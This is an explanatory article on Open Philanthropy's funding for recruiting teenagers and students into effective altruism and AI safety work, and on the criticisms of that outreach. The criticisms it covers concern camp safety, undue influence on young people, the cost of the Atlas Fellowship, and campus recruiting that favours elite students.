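The program's aims changed while it was open. In his August 2022 update, Rose added a category for projects that would bring more people suited to AI safety research into that field, such as AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by EA Cambridge. The 2021 request had included two AI safety ideas among its ten, so this changed the program's emphasis more than its direction. Rose also invited in-person programs for people of high-school age or older, and told a commenter that projects for mid-career technology workers could qualify. He pointed student groups to a separate scheme, the University Group Organizer Fellowship, which could support groups devoted to AI safety or to clear thinking as well as EA groups.

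The team was also changing how it described itself. In 2022 Rose said he worked on "Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth". Good Ventures filed the Eon grant of January 2023 under growing and empowering the EA community, while Open Philanthropy's own entry for the same grant referred instead to people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. The records for grants made in 2024 use the team's later name, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and the wording of the request changed in a similar way.

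In August 2024 two new programs replaced the request. One covers only risks from transformative AI, which Open Philanthropy defined as AI progress that changes civilization at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. It pays for projects that bring new people into work on these risks, support those already doing it, or improve public discussion of the subject. It isn't mainly for research itself. Open Philanthropy had already made similar grants to BlueDot's online courses, the MATS research program in Berkeley, and ML4Good's short, intensive courses around the world.

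Open Philanthropy again made up examples for applicants, this time with different audiences. The examples included a retreat for law students, an information security course for software engineers, a conference for economists, and a London meetup for mid-career professionals. None was specifically for high-school students.

The second program covers courses, fellowships, conferences, retreats and similar events on a wider range of subjects, including EA, biosecurity, forecasting, and the use of AI to improve reasoning. Rose and Bergal opened it to projects for people at any career stage. Past examples listed by Coefficient Giving include Condor Camp, a summer program for Brazilian students interested in existential risk, and Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main series of conferences. Applicants with an AI project could use either program, and their choice was unlikely to affect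 the result.

The two programs have dropped the request's focus on ages 15 to 25, although organizers of a camp for teenagers can still apply. Neither clearly covers podcasts, books and videos about the long-term future in general, which the request had encouraged. A video series on AI risk fits the first program, but the makers of one on longtermist philosophy would have to use the team's general application, which remained available for projects that only the old request had covered.

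Both programs continued after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. In March 2026 the AI program was still taking applications, and UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) forwarded the invitation to the university's science faculty. Coefficient Giving lists the events program as open until further notice, but now expects most decisions to take up to three months instead of eight weeks. Rose directs the capacity-building work and is also on the team of a broader fund, described in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which has given more than $400 million and still supports projects that strengthen the EA movement.

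Students are still part of the AI program's audience. According to Longterm Wiki, the program made two payments totaling $380,800 for a summer research fellowship at the University of Chicago, in which undergraduates and graduate students work on their own projects about AI and other existential risks.

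## What are the objections to recruiting teenagers and students, and what are the replies?

Critics have made four main objections: camps can put teenagers in danger, young people are too easy to influence, some programs have spent far too much on them, and recruiting on campuses brings in the wrong mix of people. Most of these critics were discussing youth outreach in general or some other project, but Adam Steinberg complained about the focus on elite students in a comment on the request itself.

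### Safety

In September 2020, ten months before the request, Shlegeris wrote a post on high-school outreach that mentioned the risk of abuse at in-person programs for minors in one line. Matthew van der Merwe commented three days later that the risk deserved more than a brief mention, because something had already gone wrong at ESPR, one of the two camps Shlegeris had described as promising.

CFAR, which helped run ESPR, let a man assist there who was later credibly accused of serious abuse. According to the CFAR statement that van der Merwe quoted, the man invited a student, who was a minor, to leave camp early and join him at the Burning Man festival, after persuading a CFAR staff member to ask the camp director for permission to invite the student. Several other staff members stepped in to prevent the trip, but the student had already decided not to go. CFAR called its decision to let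 the man assist "particularly unwise" and said it did not believe any students were harmed.

Van der Merwe called this a terrible track record and thought it was a strong reason not to do more of this outreach without a high degree of assurance that organizers had learned from it. His comment was the most upvoted under the post, but nobody replied to it there.

Several staff members objected, which is some comfort. Still, a colleague helped the man get as far as he did, at a small camp run partly by professional workshop organizers. Vetting every adult would be harder in the much larger programs that Bergal and Zabel wanted.

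Shlegeris wrote at more length about harm from the ideas themselves. He thought the rationality community could leave young people feeling isolated and alienated from society, so that they stopped bothering with grades or college applications. He also thought a teenager who decides that only AI safety matters might give up doing mathematics for fun and end up a worse thinker. He suspected that the young were more vulnerable to the disorientation some people feel when they think about AI risk. He added that a few people in the rationality community seem to "decide to become monks or something". He didn't have that last worry about EA, and he thought none of the drawbacks was decisive.

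The request proposed a monthly rationality workshop, but other people in the discussion also saw more danger in rationality than in EA. Neel Nanda described his time at ESPR as incredibly positive but knew people who had pretty negative experiences there, much more with the rationality side than the EA side. Jessica McCurdy, who had helped run Yale's EA group, thought the risks of teaching rationality alone outweighed the benefits. She was more hopeful about EA courses, which could explicitly teach students to keep their other interests.

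The main practical reply is a notice to organizers from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2021). CEA accepted that work with school students has risks that are absent or rarer with adults. It thought organizers should track and reduce those risks, but that they would not normally justify significantly changing, delaying or shrinking a project. It asked organizers to fill in a one-minute form, and offered them advice and introductions to others doing similar work. In a later note, CEA warned that it might have limited capacity to advise.

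A voluntary form mostly reaches organizers who are already careful. Open Philanthropy could have gone further by announcing that it would fund only programs with proper staff checks and supervision.

### Influence on the young

Shlegeris thought one advantage of recruiting younger people was that they might be easier to "convert", because they have lower standards for whether a recruiter is knowledgeable or interesting. A critic would see that as a good reason not to recruit them. If a 16-year-old accepts a case that wouldn't convince an adult, her agreement is poor evidence that she has thought it through.

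Several commenters disliked talk of "converting" people. Shlegeris defended the term as standard marketing language, but Ryan Carey replied that marketers use it for a specific action, such as buying a product, and that without one it sounded like changing someone's religion. Another commenter thought the term especially dangerous in discussions of high-school students, given how many cults and near-cults had grown up in communities close to EA. Todd said he tried to give people information that would help them make better decisions by their own lights, which seems a healthier aim than conversion.

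Nanda had attended ESPR as a student and was satisfied with it, but he found outreach to high-school students more ethically questionable than outreach at universities. He thought high-school students were significantly more impressionable, especially around people they respect. He admitted that this was also true of college students to a lesser degree, so the line he drew between the two groups was somewhat arbitrary.

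One commenter replied that teenagers will pick up somebody's values anyway, so EA might as well carefully offer its own. Nanda answered that the amount of influence matters, and that by default people don't face such strong, deliberate influence. Another commenter, Linch, added that EA's values are more totalizing than most of the alternatives and harder to leave behind.

Nanda's answer seems right about most schools but wrong about many families. Many teenagers grow up with strong, deliberate religious teaching, for example, though their parents usually chose it. Parents had barely come up in this discussion until a commenter asked what they would think. If a teenager reads about EA and then donates her pocket money, changes her career plans or decides to move abroad, her parents have a much stronger claim to object than the parents of a 22-year-old would. The "influenced anyway" reply is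 convincing for a free book or a talk, which a student can ignore, but less so for two weeks away from home with admired adults who share one outlook.

In a small set of interviews posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who came to EA as teenagers were mostly glad they did. One said his life would have been much worse without the ideas. Another had had few friends for most of his life and now had many. A third argued that morally serious teenagers will find a cause somewhere, perhaps climate activism or socialism, so EA should be one of the options. But a professor worried that young people who took the lesson about maximizing too far could become pretty unhappy, and one enthusiast warned that it is almost always bad to belong to only one community.

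The interviewer had gathered these people in a group chat, so anyone who had left in disgust was unlikely to be there. Most of them had also found the ideas on their own, through a podcast, a blog, a piece of online fiction or a philosophy textbook from a lawn sale. Their stories therefore support letting teenagers come across EA much more than they support actively recruiting them.

The objection has persisted, with Joey (2024) writing in *Joey's Quick takes* that outreach to people under 20 always made him cringe, even though he thought EA outreach could do good in many circumstances. He felt it targeted the young and naive, which shouldn't be necessary if the ideas are good. Like Hurford, he worried that young recruits would drift away before they could have an impact. Yet he had found EA in his early twenties and believed he would have benefited from hearing about it as a teenager.

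*Pitfalls to consider when community building with young people* raises the opposite worry, that some recruits will stay because leaving is hard. The concern is about people who join at university or in high school and then spend their whole careers inside EA organizations. Around graduation, many are short of money and unsure what to do next, so the familiar option is very attractive. The two worries can apply to different people, and an organizer who counts only how many recruits remain would miss those who feel stuck.

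### Money and the Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship drew the sharpest complaints about money. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder announced it in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (April 2022), offering about 100 high-school students from around the world a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer program. The money came from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

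Atlas isn't among the projects Rose named as funded through the request, and Open Philanthropy's description of the first grant doesn't mention the request, so it's safest to treat Atlas as a similar project with the same funder. It looks like a grander version of the request's hypothetical Berkeley scholarship, but for high-school students instead of undergraduates.

Open Philanthropy's *Atlas Fellowship* lists three grants. The first, for $5 million in March 2022, was nearly as large as the request's known funding for its entire first year. The second was for $1.8 million in December 2022. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023) records the third, for $2 million in April 2023, which brought the total to $8.8 million.

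The founders argued that many important problems are short of talented people, while much of the world's talent is stuck in high school. Their announcement complained of teenagers who spend their free time rowing to get into Harvard. The founders thought that with money and good company, these teenagers might start on something that matters instead.

After the December grant, a rejected applicant who had attended SPARC asked on the forum why high-school students needed $50,000 each. The critic added up the prizes:

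$50,000 × 100 + $12,000 × 20 + $1,000 × 500 + $1,000,000 = $6,740,000

The $1,000 awards went to finalists, and the last million was a fund for fellows' projects. The sum is correct, but it is the most Atlas could have paid out in prizes, and one fellow reported that many had spent little of their scholarships. The critic also estimated that each fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000, including instructors and venues. The prizes average $67,400 across 100 fellows, which leaves $13,000 to $23,000 per fellow for the program. That's believable, since the Apollo Fellowship in Oxford cost about $10,700 per student.

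The critic thought the money spent on each fellow could save more than 20 lives if it went to the Against Malaria Foundation. SPARC and ESPR already attracted gifted students without large scholarships, and the critic suspected that $5,000 with no conditions would have drawn just as many good applicants. Some fellows reportedly had parents who could easily pay for college.

Defenders replied that a few people may do most of the good, in which case it's worth paying a lot to attract one exceptional student. One argued that the prize should be bigger if applicants were rich, because a small prize wouldn't tempt them. That makes sense if the only aim is to attract them, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the money a scholarship.

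Fellows made a better case, saying that most large scholarships pay only for college, whereas this one could also pay for research, tutors or travel to conferences. One fellow who could afford college said the money let him consider a year abroad at a company he believed in, which his parents probably wouldn't have paid for. Another, whose parents planned to give her nothing after she left home, expected to borrow about $150,000 even with the scholarship.

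That fellow also cited a poll that 50 to 60 fellows answered. Seven said their parents were already paying for everything and nine had full scholarships, while 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. A skeptic pointed out that fellows who thought more money might follow had a reason to say yes. Even so, the poll makes it unlikely that most fellows had no use for the money.

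In 2023 Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000, according to its second announcement titled *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. Comparing the two years' applicants would be a fairly good test of whether the larger sum attracted better students, though the program was also better known by 2023.

Atlas announced in November 2023 that it would run no more programs. Vollmer gave three reasons in the closing letter (Atlas Fellowship, 2023). He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funding was no longer likely to support that. The program had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. With AI advancing quickly, he and other staff also expected to do more good by working directly on AI safety.

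The funding had changed, because the collapse of Bankman-Fried's company FTX a year earlier had ended the Future Fund. But Open Philanthropy had kept paying, so money was probably not the only reason. Vollmer gave no figures for the program's effects. Atlas took 111 fellows in 2022, so its six mentions in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey would be quite a good result if they all came from fellows who went on to useful work. Even then, it isn't clear that the program was good value at $50,000 per fellow.

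### Elite students and careful thinkers

Steinberg's objection, in a comment of November 2021, applies most directly to Bergal and Zabel's plans. He thought they were concentrating on students at elite schools, or elite students at other schools, and on people heading for university. He wrote that charities need staff at many levels, and that people in all sorts of jobs could use these ideas in their work, giving, volunteering and voting. He liked another commenter's suggestion of sending career material to school guidance counselors across the United States.

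If the outreach is meant to make EA a broad social movement, Steinberg is right that selecting olympiad winners is a strange way to do it. Selecting for unusual ability makes more sense if the aim is to fill the demanding research and leadership jobs that Bergal and Zabel had in mind.

However, students at prestigious schools are not necessarily the most promising. A commenter on Shlegeris's post had proposed focusing on a few British schools whose pupils tend to become influential, while admitting that this raised problems of fairness. Nanda doubted it would work, because he expected a school like Eton to select strongly for future influence but not for interest in EA. Test scores and competition results are also imperfect measures of promise, because they partly reflect who had good teachers. An Atlas finalist complained that essays favor students whose schools teach them how to present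 themselves.

Another critic, who had been interested in EA before university but avoided the student group there, argued that focusing on the number of recruits repels careful thinkers. Some organizers read introductory talks from scripts and recorded details of private conversations in a database without asking. When a friend of the critic raised objections in an introductory course, the organizers thanked him, gave no satisfying answers, and kept building on the claims he had disputed.

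The critic imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice has met many people with strange, persuasive theories, so she argues and reserves judgment. Bob is unsure what to do with his life and hopes someone will tell him. An organizer who wants more committed members by the end of the year will spend time on Bob. If many groups do the same, and their recruits become the next organizers, the movement will gradually fill with people like Bob. It could still look successful, because nobody counts the people who attend one talk and never return.

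A skeptical reader fairly replied that Alice and Bob were invented, and that one could just as easily invent a skeptic who loves EA and an aimless believer who joins another society. The rest of the evidence was mostly anecdotal. For example, a Cambridge organizer reported overhearing about ten groups of three call EA a cult at a fair that 2,000 to 3,000 people passed through. The critic sensibly suggested offering pizza to people who drop out of introductory courses and asking them why they left. Open Philanthropy's surveys can't show this because they mostly reached people who had stayed.

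Press criticism focused on universities. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, described AI safety groups on about 20 American and European campuses. Open Philanthropy's fellowship for student organizers, which was separate from the request, paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses. The article also reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline, but that figure included funding for think tanks and research as well as recruitment.

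Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start Stanford's group, planned to "funnel" the most promising students from a broad pool toward AI safety work. To protect the group's reputation, he would put students first and avoid targeting AI professors who did not share its views. His email advertising a seminar offered free bubble tea and did not mention EA or longtermism. He said he understood why some people found the movement cultish.

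Leaving out EA may have been reasonable for a seminar on AI, since people can worry about AI without accepting longtermism. Avoiding skeptical professors is harder to defend, because they are best placed to spot a bad argument. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped teach a course on human extinction, similarly complained that the movement's online forums, which worked somewhat like peer review, cut out academia and its experts.

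Timnit Gebru, formerly a co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, objected to the cause as well as the recruiting. "The conversation is just hijacked," she said. She and other AI ethicists argued that the cause drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, agreed that those harms deserved a robust response, but said the more speculative risks had been getting too little attention, as pandemics had before COVID-19. AI has become far more capable since 2023, which supports Levine's view of the risks but doesn't show that students were recruited well.

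### Students or experienced professionals?

Some critics would rather recruit people who already have useful skills. At one gathering of EA leaders, participants ranked government and policy expertise, management, and the ability to set priorities above technical AI skill among the talents the movement lacked. People usually learn to manage others by doing it for years, so even a 19-year-old who is gifted at mathematics won't have that skill soon. Some people in the movement also worry that it gives young members leadership positions before they are emotionally ready.

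A commenter replying to *The mistakes of focusing on student outreach in EA* defended campus recruiting, arguing that most projects need only a few senior managers and can fill their other jobs with talented junior people, who are also much easier to recruit. The commenter wanted extra efforts to find senior people with particular skills, but expected those efforts to bring in far fewer recruits.

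This is a good argument about numbers, but if a field has too few managers, each new junior hire makes the shortage worse, and one experienced recruit might be worth several students. Professionals also tend to start useful work sooner, which matters more if powerful AI is close. Open Philanthropy had moved partly toward this view by August 2024, when several of its examples for new AI projects involved working professionals.
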